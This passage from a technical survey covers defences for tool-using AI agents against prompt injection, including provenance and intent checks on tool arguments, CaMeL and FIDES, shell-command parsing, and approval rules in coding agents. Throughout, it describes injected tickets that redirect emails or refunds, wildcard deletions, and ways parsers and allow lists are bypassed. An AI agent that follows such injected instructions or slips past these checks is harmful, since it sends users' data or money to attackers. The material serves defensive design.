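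The last point is convincing, and so is the rest of the argument when the document is the user's own TODO list. The argument is weaker when a stranger wrote the document. If the employee says "do what the customer asks in this ticket", she probably means a refund or a replacement for that customer's own order, and she isn't allowing the customer to direct refunds to other accounts. Sapien's generator would have to infer that limit from text the customer controls, and the evaluation rightly counts such cases as lost.

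The same problem can arise without delegation, because a request may contain somebody else's words. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence's checks on 285 unauthorized calls, and with every check in place it accepted five. All five came from one AgentDojo task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The source check passed because the account number was in the request. An employee who pastes a customer's email into the task box creates the same risk, so the harness should keep pasted text separate from the instruction and treat it as a document.

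A gateway can limit the damage by requiring every call to satisfy both the fixed policy and the task policy. It would then block a refund above $500 even if a ticket's text controlled the task policy. But Progent applies its fixed rules first and uses the task policy only if they neither allow nor forbid the call. If the shop wrote its limit as the fixed rule "allow refunds up to $500", every refund under $500 would skip the task policy, and call C would go through. If the rule were "forbid refunds above $500" instead, the task policy would still decide on smaller refunds.

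## Checking destinations: recipients, accounts, addresses and file paths

A task policy for order 1042 can stop call D by comparing the receipt's recipient with the address on the order, without restricting the body of the email. Destinations need stricter checks than message bodies because they determine who gets the money or the data, and a task usually has only one or two correct destinations. A message body can be written in many acceptable ways and often has to include a stranger's words. The shop can send its customer a correction if a receipt contains a wrong sentence, but it can't retrieve a receipt sent to someone else.

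*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but should not influence the recipient. A gateway with one rule for the whole call must either block every email that draws on the page, which prevents the task, or allow them all, which lets an injection redirect the summary. The gateway therefore has to check each argument separately.

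### Five steps, applied to call D

In call D, the agent tries to send the receipt to an outside address that appears in the ticket. The gateway could check that address as follows:

1. It looks up the argument's role. The "to" field of the email tool is a destination, so the strict rules apply.
2. It normalizes the value, which means putting it into one standard form for comparison.
3. It resolves aliases and redirects. The employee wrote "the customer", so the gateway reads order 1042 to find the address those words stand for.
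4. It finds the value's provenance. The proposed address appears in the ticket and not in the order record, so it came from text that an outsider wrote.
5. It compares the value with what the user authorized. The address on the order is different, so the gateway denies the call.

A gateway can easily assign an argument the wrong role if it relies on the argument's name. Fan and colleagues use six roles: target (their term for a destination), command, credential, content, selector (which picks out an object) and control (which changes how a tool behaves). The order number in a refund call determines whose account receives the money, so the shop should treat it as a destination, even though it looks like a selector. A field called "query" can be content in one tool and close to a command in another.

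Normalization has to make different spellings of the same address match without making different addresses match. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a checker between an agent's model and its tools. It converts look-alike letters, removes invisible characters, and decodes web addresses and file paths before comparing them. Its developers still found two bugs in the comparisons. The first left punctuation on the end of web addresses. The second treated a list of recipients as a single string, so an attacker's address could pass if the agent added it to a correct list. They fixed the second by checking each recipient separately. For a file path, the gateway should also work out the real location, because a path can contain steps up to a parent folder or pass through a link to somewhere else.

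Resolving aliases requires a trusted directory. IntentFlow has a hand-curated directory of 15 entries with 77 aliases, such as "my manager", and a hand-curated registry of 11 network endpoints with 46 aliases. The registry also follows redirects, because an approved web address may forward the request elsewhere. The executor then has to refuse any redirect the gateway has not checked. A fixed directory would not help with "the customer", who is a different person in every ticket, so the shop's gateway needs to look up the order each time.

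The simplest way to find where a value came from is to search for it in everything the agent has read. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which, like ToolFence, limits where each value may come from. A planning model names the permitted source for each important argument after reading only the request and the tool descriptions. A flight number, for example, may come only from the flight search. If a malicious hotel listing contains a flight number and the agent tries to book that flight, AuthGraph looks for the number in the flight results, doesn't find it and blocks the booking. With GPT-4o as the agent, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a similar system, ROPE, which accepts sensitive values only from the user, a source the user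 authorized or an authoritative record about the user.

These checks do not help if the attacker controls the permitted source, a case Wang and colleagues exclude. If someone takes over a customer's account and changes its email address, call D passes every step. The shop has to protect that record separately, for instance by confirming any change through the old address.

The gateway may also deny a receipt that the customer wanted, because customers sometimes write "please use my new email address" in support tickets. The gateway cannot determine whether the customer or an impostor wrote that, so it should refer the request to the employee.

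### Keeping track of where a value came from

Searching for text works poorly when values move around. Suppose the agent copies the address from the ticket into an internal note and reads the note ten minutes later. If the gateway records only the latest source, the address now appears to come from the shop's own notes. PACT, the system that Fan and colleagues built, therefore keeps the full history. When a value *z* derives from *x* and *y*,

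origins(z) = origins(x) ∪ origins(y) and trust(z) = min(trust(x), trust(y)).

Copying or combining values therefore cannot make them more trusted. In a controlled test, PACT blocked every attack when it had this history, but only 80% when it didn't.

The formula assumes that the gateway can identify which values went into *z*. When a language model reads twenty documents and then writes an address, nobody can be certain which document it used. CaMeL and FIDES deal with this by limiting what the planning model reads.

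### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan, records where the data came from and applies security policies before each tool call.

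The plan is a Python program. For the support agent, a simplified version might be:

```python
order = get_order("1042")
ticket = read_ticket()
issue = quarantined_llm("Describe the problem in one line", ticket)
issue_refund("1042", 48.00)
send_email(to=order.customer_email, body=make_receipt(order, issue))
```

An injection in the ticket could make the quarantined model write a false description, which would appear in the receipt. But the injection could not add a line to the program or change where the recipient comes from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't create a new one.

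This guarantee alone would not stop call D if the privileged model had written a slightly different plan. Suppose the fifth line asked the quarantined model to find the customer's address in the ticket, then used the answer as the recipient. The program would run as written and send the receipt to the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL tags each value with its source and permitted readers. These tags are called capabilities, though they differ from Hardy's. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a CaMeL policy is a Python function that inspects a tool call and its arguments, then returns a decision with a reason. The email tool's function could reject a recipient that came from the ticket but accept a body that did.

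Somebody has to write those functions, and the choices are not obvious. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* used no policies in its experiments, because any choice among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. But policies make a large difference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL. With one model and no policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

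The same runs exposed a weakness in planning first. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had to write the plan without seeing the file, so it wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. Without policy checks, an injection in the file could use any tool and still stay within the plan.

Estimates of CaMeL's effect on ordinary work vary widely. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives its success rate on AgentDojo as 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. Li and colleagues, who tested CaMeL against their own ToolFence, measured 43.1% with CaMeL and 66.3% without defences, using Qwen3-max. Fan and colleagues measured 30.9% with CaMeL and 59.8% without, using GPT-4o mini. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in either of these later comparisons. The choice of model probably explains part of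 the variation, since the privileged model has to write a correct program for data it has never seen, and weaker models do this badly. CaMeL was also slow in Li and colleagues' runs, taking 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 for the undefended agent.

### FIDES: labels for integrity and confidentiality

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary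 of both.

This quickly stops an ordinary agent from working, because once the ticket enters the model's context, everything the model writes counts as untrusted, including a correct email address. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model summarize it into another variable. The gateway can then require a trusted recipient for an email and still accept an untrusted body.

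Some tasks require the planning model to use information from the text. It can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policies block most consequential calls after that. As a compromise, FIDES can have the quarantined model return only a yes or no, for instance on whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may accept that answer because a single bit cannot contain an injected instruction.

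Costa and colleagues use two basic policies, which can apply together or separately. The first allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted, though a tool's policy can exempt arguments such as a message body. The second allows a call to send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. Either policy would stop call D, because the decision to use the ticket's address depends on untrusted text and the owner of that address isn't permitted to read the receipt. The second would also stop call E, provided the other customer's data had kept its label.

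FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means that the agent cannot copy secret data directly to a place where outsiders can read it. The choice, order and timing of its calls can still reveal something about the data. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that both FIDES and CaMeL assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

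On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none against FIDES with its policies on. The next table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

| AgentDojo setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
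| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Outside travel, hiding untrusted text recovered a good part of the task completions lost to the policies. Travel was an exception for two reasons. The policies hardly affected the basic agent there, since many travel tools may run in an untrusted context, and GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, since those tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file.

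Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to systems like FIDES. Many agent products ask a person to approve every consequential call, so the undefended agent's high score assumes unlimited human help. If only tasks completed without any approval count, the undefended agent scores 24.3% on AgentDojo with o3-mini and FIDES scores 50.1%. Their system, Prudentia, reaches 59.1% by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. An email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten, but that approval covers anything an attacker has hidden in it, so the user has to read the email carefully. Their objection to the comparisons is convincing for products that ask about every consequential call, but weaker for an agent that already runs most calls without asking.

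### Who writes the labels

Labels take work to set up. Costa and colleagues wrote wrapper functions that label each field when a tool returns it. They decided which fields were untrusted by checking which ones AgentDojo's attacks use. This gave them a clear baseline for a benchmark, but the shop can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The shop would have to check who can write to each field in its records. It can trust order numbers and charges, which its system assigns, but not names, ticket messages or delivery notes, which customers type themselves. The delivery note is in the same order record as the charges, so if someone labels the whole record "trusted", any injection in the note is trusted too.

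PACT is designed to automate much of this work. It drafts roles from each tool's description, then infers provenance at runtime using text matching, fixed rules and, for unclear cases, a language model. On 20 real MCP tools, it correctly assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of provenance labels. In uncertain cases, it assigns the stricter label, so many of its mistakes block legitimate calls.

In Fan and colleagues' full AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o mini, an agent with PACT completed 46.4% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for CaMeL, and no attack succeeded against either. They attribute the advantage to PACT's separate check on each argument, and say that CaMeL and FIDES judge only the whole call. That claim seems too strong, since a CaMeL policy can inspect individual arguments and FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. The policies and CaMeL's need for a complete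 plan may explain the difference as much as PACT's per-argument checks do.

### Trusted values that nobody asked for

Even a perfect provenance check misses values that come from a trusted source but that the user never asked for. Ameur and colleagues call these values *trusted-but-unauthorized*. In their example, a user says "Send the Q3 summary to my manager", and the agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address by mistake. The check accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source. Such values can come from an outdated directory, an old email thread or a document planted by an insider. Call C also fits the description if the agent found the other customer's order number in the shop's own database.

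AuthGraph could make the same mistake. If its plan permits any recipient from the directory, the legal team's address would be allowed. Ameur and colleagues infer this from AuthGraph's design and did not test it.

IntentFlow therefore requires two conditions. A value *v* for argument *a* is safe only if

IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P).

IntentFlow uses an intent contract, which lists the recipients, paths and other values that the user's request authorizes, and a provenance policy, which limits where values for each role may come from. A language model drafts the contract from the request, and ordinary code tidies it up. A destination must match the contract after normalization or appear in the request. IntentFlow also ties each approval to a hash of the call.

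The main test had 200 attacks, each paired with a harmless version of the same task. The table shows how many attacks got through, with and without parts of IntentFlow.

| Check | Attacks executed, of 200 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 200 | 100% |
| Provenance alone | 101 | 50.5% |
| Comparison with the user's intent alone | 74 | 37.0% |
| IntentFlow without its endpoint registry and query checks | 48 | 24.0% |
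| Full IntentFlow | 24 | 12.0% |

All five ran all 200 harmless tasks. Full IntentFlow stopped all 134 attacks on a destination or an attachment, and all 34 on database queries, for which it has separate checks. The other 32 attacks changed content or payload fields, and 24 of them succeeded. The 12% figure (24 of 200 attacks) therefore depends on how many content attacks the benchmark includes.

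In this test, the comparison with intent stopped all 126 attacks on recipients, meeting participants, file paths and endpoints on its own. Ameur and colleagues estimate that provenance added at most 16 blocks, for attachments and calendar dates. Provenance could matter more in practice, because the test supplied correct intent contracts and a model may draft wrong ones.

A second set contained 50 attacks that used values that were trusted but unauthorized. Checking provenance alone let all 50 through, while IntentFlow blocked them all. Both ran all 50 harmless tasks. A check in the style of CaMeL also blocked every attack but rejected 16 harmless tasks, because it required every destination to appear word for word in the request. Three of the 16 used an alias for a person and 13 used one for an endpoint. These rejections are mainly due to literal matching, since a real CaMeL plan can look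 up a colleague's address in a directory.

### How far the IntentFlow results can be trusted

Ameur and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. One template generator produced the main benchmark. The tests supplied IntentFlow with correct intent contracts and, for the 200 main attacks, identified the documents that contained injections, which no company would know in advance. When GPT-4o mini wrote the contracts for those attacks and their harmless versions, no decision changed. Ameur and colleagues reasonably conclude that the benchmark is not a demanding test of contract writing.

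The roles were also given to IntentFlow. When it had to infer them for 150 arguments from six outside connectors, it missed 25.9% of the arguments that should have had the strict check. An argument with a missed role skips that check, so the result of zero out of 134 holds only when somebody has declared the roles correctly. The shop has few enough tools to declare the roles by hand.

The comparisons with other systems are weak evidence because Ameur and colleagues wrote simplified versions of those systems that left out the language models. The researchers make no claim about which system is best.

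Endpoints disrupted legitimate work the most. In a separate test with 30 attacks and 30 harmless requests, IntentFlow stopped every attack but ran only 14 of the harmless requests, because it could not match the others to a known endpoint. A version that failed open, letting unresolved endpoints through, allowed 5 attacks and still ran only 14 harmless requests. When IntentFlow referred the unresolved cases to a person, 28 of the 30 harmless requests ran and no attack succeeded, but this test assumed that the person always answered correctly.

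IntentFlow also accepts any value that appears in the user's request, even if the value is only part of a longer address, or is a file the user named as the source when the call needs a target. It would be safer to match whole values and check that each one is used for the purpose given in the request.

The most realistic test used a live GPT-4o mini agent but still relied on correct contracts and injection labels. The agent proposed the attacker's value in 17 of 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. IntentFlow also let 48 of 50 ordinary tasks run, all of them email requests.

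### Approved domains and shared services

Companies often write destination rules as a list of approved domains, such as company.com. This works well when each domain belongs to one party and the attacker uses a different domain. Ameur and colleagues replayed 20 attacks adapted from AgentDojo against a Progent-style check that used such a list. The check stopped 19 of the attacks and allowed all 20 ordinary tasks, because the tasks used only a few legitimate domains.

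On the trusted-but-unauthorized set, the same check let through all 15 attacks with a wrong recipient, probably because the right and wrong recipients shared a domain, as the manager and the legal team do. A shared domain shows that both addresses belong to the company, but not which one the user asked for.

The problem is worse when strangers share a domain. Most of the shop's customers have addresses at a few large mail providers. Approving those providers' domains lets the agent email the customers, but also anyone else with an account there, including the person who planted the address in call D. The same applies to cloud storage, code hosting, payment platforms and chat services. If the shop keeps its exports with a storage company, it has to approve that company's domain, but an attacker can open an account there too. Uploads to the two accounts can look the same at a network exit proxy.

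The finer check identifies the specific destination within the service. For email, this is the complete address. For other services, it may be a payment account, a storage bucket (a named container for files), a code repository or a channel in a chat workspace. The gateway compares the whole identifier, not just the domain, with the one the task calls for.

Many services use the access key sent with a request, rather than the web address, to identify the account, so the same address can lead to the shop's account or a stranger's. The gateway should attach the shop's own key to every such call and reject any call that already carries a different key. This is another reason to keep credentials away from the agent.

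Data sent to the right account can still reach the wrong people, because a storage bucket may be open to the public or a chat channel may include outside contractors. FIDES's confidentiality policy helps here because it compares the readers of a channel, such as everyone in a group chat, with the people allowed to read the data. The gateway needs to fetch the list of members just before the message goes out.

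File paths raise the same issue, with a folder in place of a domain. Approving the whole exports folder would permit call F, so the gateway should look up which file belongs to order 1042 and compare the complete path. This comparison is simple if the agent has a deletion tool that takes a single path. But the support agent can delete files only by running a server command, so the gateway must first work out which files the command would affect.

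## Checking commands, database queries and code

The command tool that the support agent uses to delete files has a single argument, a string that can hold a whole program. These are the correct deletion and call F:

```json
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "rm /srv/exports/1042.csv"}}
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "rm /srv/exports/*.csv"}}
```

The program `rm` deletes files, and the asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any text. Before `rm` starts, the shell, which interprets commands, replaces the wildcard pattern with the names of all matching files. Both calls use the same tool, field, program and folder, and both pass a schema check because each argument is a string. Call F does not list the files it would delete, because they depend on what is in the folder when the command runs. Even a narrower pattern can match the wrong files. For example, `1042*.csv`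 would also match the export for order 10425.

Tools that accept database queries or code have the same problem. A query can read a row or empty a table, and a tool that runs Python can do whatever the server lets the Python process do.

### Text patterns

The simplest check searches a command, query or piece of code for forbidden text, such as the name of a deletion program. It is quick to write and takes almost no time to run, but it catches only what its author listed. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Depending on the kind of gap considered, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block the operations they targeted. Some list writers had overlooked lesser-known programs, and others had deliberately left out programs with many legitimate uses. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average.

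Text patterns also block harmless work, as when AEGIS flagged ordinary database queries because they contained "or". A pattern that forbids `rm` would stop both call F and the correct deletion. One that forbids wildcards would stop call F and allow the correct deletion, but it would also block harmless commands, such as one that uses a wildcard to list the CSV files in a folder.

### Parsing a command

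A stronger check parses the command string into a tree of programs, their arguments and the files that receive their output. One line can hold several commands, and one command can contain another whose output becomes an argument. The gateway can use the tree to apply its rules to every command, so a forbidden command doesn't get through just because it follows an allowed one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checker that puts each command into a standard form, parses it and calculates a risk score:

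score = w₁ · meaning + w₂ · path + w₃ · pattern + w₄ · structure

The weights add up to one. "Meaning" depends on what kind of program the command runs, and "path" depends on which files it touches and how. For example, reading a system file scores low, while writing to it scores high. "Pattern" covers known dangerous idioms, and "structure" covers features such as suspicious nesting. CARE allows commands with low scores and denies those with high scores. It sends those in between to a judge model, unless the evidence already justifies a denial.

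On a test set balanced between harmful and harmless commands, CARE wrongly flagged 0.91% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged commands that were harmful with the share of harmful commands it flagged, was 85.64%, compared with 72.62% for the best set of fixed rules tested. Removing the judge model lowered CARE's score only to 84.99% and cut the average time per command from 2.32 to 0.34 milliseconds. These are good results for such a fast check, but if half the commands were harmful, the figures imply that CARE missed about a quarter of the harmful ones. CARE also doesn't receive the user's request, so it might flag call F as a risky deletion but can't determine that the employee wanted only one file deleted.

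Parsing also adds a risk, because the gateway's parser may interpret a command differently from the shell. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested for this in eight coding agents, which write and run software. The test passed each command to the agent's own checker, ran it separately in an isolated shell, and compared the checker's decision with what the command did. A flaw in a parser library that Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use could hide a second command from the checker, so even an explicit rule against that command had no effect. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found the same kind of mismatch with JSON.

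Such flaws are common. Li counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands, 113 for OpenClaw and 58 for ten other agents. Liu and colleagues cite one of them, CVE-2025-66032, which concerned Claude Code's check for read-only commands, as an example of a parsing gap. When Li replayed 33 attacks from advisories against the eight checkers, each let through between 2 and 21. A vendor should therefore test its checker against flaws reported in other products.

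The remedy is to parse the command once and run the parsed result. Li's ShellPlan turns a command into a plan, checks the plan, and then starts each program directly, without passing the text to a shell. It accepts only part of the shell's language and refers anything else to a person.

### Allowing programs and their options

The gateway can list the programs an agent may run, rather than those it may not, and deny or hold everything else. If someone forgets to list a program, the mistake shows up as a refusal, as it does with default denial in Cedar.

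A list of allowed programs is still too coarse, because many programs that people use only to inspect files can also write a file or start another program when given certain arguments. In Li's tests, 55 commands did this using only programs that the policy allowed. All eight checkers let some of these commands through, from 9 for Continue to 47 for Qwen Code. Mistral Vibe let 20 through, even though it has handwritten guards for 15 programs. In these cases, the checker parsed the command correctly and identified the program that would run, but did not account for what the arguments would make it do.

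A stricter rule also lists the options each program may take and how many file names it may receive. An early version of ShellPlan without these lists allowed 32 of the 55 commands, and the finished version allowed none. ShellPlan also expands wildcards itself, then checks the arguments again. A similar check for `rm` would let the gateway compare the actual file names in call F with the one for order 1042. The shop would have to write that rule, because ShellPlan's lists cover 20 common utilities, mostly for reading and searching.

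Li also compared four setups with ten models acting as the agent:

| Check | Attacks succeeding, of 90 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's allow and deny lists | 56 | 84 | 2.1 ms |
| Judge model | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

ShellPlan stopped every attack, but it also prevented more ordinary work than the other checks. Most of this loss occurred with smaller models, and the six most capable models completed all 36 standard development tasks. Li designed both the attacks and the defence, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. However, a separate test on recorded agent sessions and outside commands also found no wrongly allowed command beyond the exceptions Li had already modelled. None of these tests counted commands that only read a confidential file, and such commands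 would matter a great deal to the shop.

The products balance safety and convenience differently. Codex's checker held 23% of 161 harmless read-only commands for approval and wrongly allowed 2 of 316 commands that were not read-only. OpenCode's checker held only 2.5% but wrongly allowed 48. ShellPlan held 7.5% and wrongly allowed none, which suggests that a better checker can reduce both kinds of error.

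### How Claude Code, Codex and Agentao decide

According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code splits a line into commands and allows the line only if it can allow every command. A deny rule applies if it matches any command in the line, even a nested one. Some built-in read-only commands normally run without a prompt, but Claude Code asks the user if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

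In Claude Code's Manual mode, call F would trigger an approval prompt unless an allow rule covered it. A rule that allowed `rm` in the exports folder would match both call F and the correct deletion, because an asterisk in a rule stands for any text. Anthropic warns that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are "fragile" and that a deny rule for a program is not a security boundary around it. To limit web access, it suggests blocking the usual download commands and allowing approved domains through a separate tool for fetching pages, with a sandbox if the limit must not be bypassed.

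Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compares the start of a command's argument list with each rule and applies the strictest decision that matches. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words and simple connecting operators. If the script contains a wildcard, a variable or a nested command, Codex treats all of it as one command for the shell. Call F contains a wildcard, so neither a rule that allows `rm` nor one that forbids it would match. Whether the call runs would then depend on Codex's other approval settings and its sandbox. A rule can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, which Codex tests when it loads the rule, so mistakes can be caught with little effort.

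OpenAI applies such rules to its own engineers. *Running Codex safely* describes a setup in which common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, while Codex blocks certain dangerous ones or asks first. For tools other than the shell, Codex relies partly on the description supplied with the tool. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before calling a tool whose description marks it as destructive, even if the description also marks it as read-only. That is the safe way to resolve the contradiction, but it doesn't help if a destructive tool isn't marked as destructive.

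An "allow" rule in Codex makes a command run outside the sandbox. Li found that Codex's read-only sandbox, used alone, prevented lasting file changes in all 55 tests with inspection programs. With allow rules for those programs, 39 of the 55 commands ran without the sandbox, even though the user had selected read-only mode. OpenAI documents what "allow" means, but someone who allows a program for viewing text probably doesn't intend to remove the protection against writing files. Li proposes keeping approval and sandboxing separate, so that approving a command never loosens the sandbox. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly distinguish between what an agent can access and when it has to ask for approval.

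Agentao, the runtime from Jin and colleagues, applies its rules to every kind of tool, in this order:

1. Deny the call if a built-in safety check classes it as unsafe.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if it matches a deny rule for this run.
4. Apply the first matching rule from the host application, which may allow, ask or deny.
5. If there is none, apply the first matching rule of the current mode. In "workspace-write" mode, for example, Agentao allows controlled file edits, asks about broad shell commands and denies destructive ones.
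6. If nothing has matched, ask when the tool requires confirmation, and allow the call when it doesn't.

Restrictions for a single run come before the host's rules, so a broad allow rule can't override them. But the host's rules come before the mode's, so if the shop wrote a host rule that allowed `rm` in the exports folder, call F would go through in workspace-write mode unless the built-in check caught it. Step 6 also lets a tool run without confirmation if its author forgot to mark it as needing it, so a deny-by-default rule at the end would be safer.

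The quality of the rules matters as much as their order. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a support agent may send a reply without review if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. The model supplies that value, so a prompt injection could raise it. Jin and colleagues have not measured how accurate Agentao's decisions are or how much they slow an agent down.

### Syntax trees for database queries

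Database queries are easier to check than shell commands because SQL, the usual query language, has a more regular structure. Suppose the shop kept its exports in a database table. A gateway could parse each query and check the type of statement, the tables it uses and the condition that selects the rows. For the support agent's task, the rule might allow one deletion from the exports table if its condition names exactly one order.

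| Query | What the tree shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `DELETE FROM exports WHERE order_id = 1042` | Deletion, exports table, order 1042 only | Allow |
| `DELETE FROM exports WHERE order_id >= 1042` | Deletion, exports table, a range of orders | Deny |
| `DELETE FROM exports` | Deletion, exports table, no condition | Deny |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE order_id = 1042` | Deletion, wrong table | Deny |

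The second query differs from the first by one character, which a text pattern could easily miss. The third is the database equivalent of call F.

The tree does not show what the database will do in response. Deleting one row may delete linked rows in other tables, or set off a trigger, code that the database runs automatically after a change. A query that appears only to read data can call a stored function that writes. The gateway therefore needs a list of approved functions and some information about how the database is set up. It should also use a parser for the same database product and version, since dialects differ and a mismatch would cause the same trouble as it does with shell commands.

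Strict rules about conditions also make the agent less useful. An analyst's agent may need queries that combine five tables, and a rule that accepts only simple conditions would reject most of them. For such an agent, the shop can allow complex queries that read data but keep the strict rule for queries that change it. It should also give the agent a database account that can delete only from the exports table, so that the database enforces that limit even if the gateway parses a query incorrectly.

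### Dry runs

A dry run shows what a call would affect before the change becomes permanent. For call F, the gateway can expand the wildcard and list the matching files. If the list contains 312 exports, a rule that allows one deletion per ticket stops the call. The gateway also has to check that the file is the one the task refers to, because a command that deletes only one file could still delete another customer's.

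The dry run's result can also go out of date. If someone adds an export afterwards, the same pattern will match one more file. The gateway should therefore pass the checked list of names to the executor, not the original pattern.

A database can close this gap completely with a transaction, a group of changes that all take effect together or not at all. The executor starts a transaction, runs the deletion and checks which rows it affected. If it affected only the export for order 1042, the executor commits the change. Otherwise, the executor rolls everything back. This also catches linked deletions if the check covers the other tables. However, the transaction may keep other users waiting while it holds its locks, and a rollback cannot recall an email that a trigger has already sent.

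*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes and keeps snapshots so that mistakes can be corrected. Its designers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. Staging reduces the need for that choice because the user can review the result once instead of approving each step.

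Many actions have no useful dry run. A dry run of a command that calls a payment service has to skip the payment, so it doesn't test the real action. A script can also behave differently in a test environment than on the real server.

### Why analysing code cannot settle every case

No gateway can correctly work out the effects of every script without running it. For example, a script might run another program, which deletes nothing, and then delete a file. The script deletes the file only if the other program finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether a script will delete a file would also have to determine whether that program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for all programs. Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what a program does.

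A checker can still be right about many scripts if it is allowed to return "unknown" for the rest. The reasons for an "unknown" are usually mundane. A script may read a path from a file that doesn't exist yet, or download code when it runs. When a coding agent runs a project's tests, it runs whatever code they contain, which is why Li excludes the npm package manager from ShellPlan's guarantee about file changes.

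In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) collected evidence about 16 tools, half of them malicious, from their descriptions, system calls, effects in a mock run and source code. Rules based on the first three kinds of evidence classified 88% of the tools correctly. Adding source analysis exposed more risky behaviour, but it also led the rules to block more harmless tools that merely had powerful features. With only 16 tools, the percentages are rough, but one would expect this result from analysis that has to consider everything a program might do.

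A gateway needs a rule for calls it can't analyse. LeanGuard, which checks each call against rules about known effects, denies those it can't analyse. Sankar and colleagues report that, during attacks in the DTap benchmark, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. Denying these calls is safe, but it prevents agents that need those tools from doing their job.

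The other common response is confinement, where the gateway lets the code run only in a sandbox. Jin and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that writes its own queries and plotting scripts and runs them inside a workspace. They suggest that a company could make the data folder read-only. A faulty script could then draw the wrong chart but couldn't damage the data, even if no one had analysed the code first.

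### Replacing the command tool with a narrow one

The support agent needs only one kind of server command, so the shop can remove the command tool and provide a tool for that job:

```json
{"name": "delete_export", "arguments": {"order_id": "1042"}}
```

The code behind it looks up the temporary export for that order and stops unless it finds exactly one. It then moves the file to a holding folder for a week before deleting it. It calls the file system directly, without a shell. The agent can't supply a wildcard or a path, so it can't propose call F.

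The narrow tool also makes the other checks useful again. The Sapien policy for order 1042 left out the deletion because deleting the export required a server command. With `delete_export`, the policy can cover the deletion with only one more step and a comparison of two order numbers. The comparison is necessary because the tool will delete another order's export if the agent supplies the wrong number. The tool's code can also contain errors, but it is short enough for a developer to read and test, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

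For databases, the equivalent is a prepared query with a gap for the order number. The database treats any text in the gap as a value, so the text cannot add a condition or a second statement to the query.

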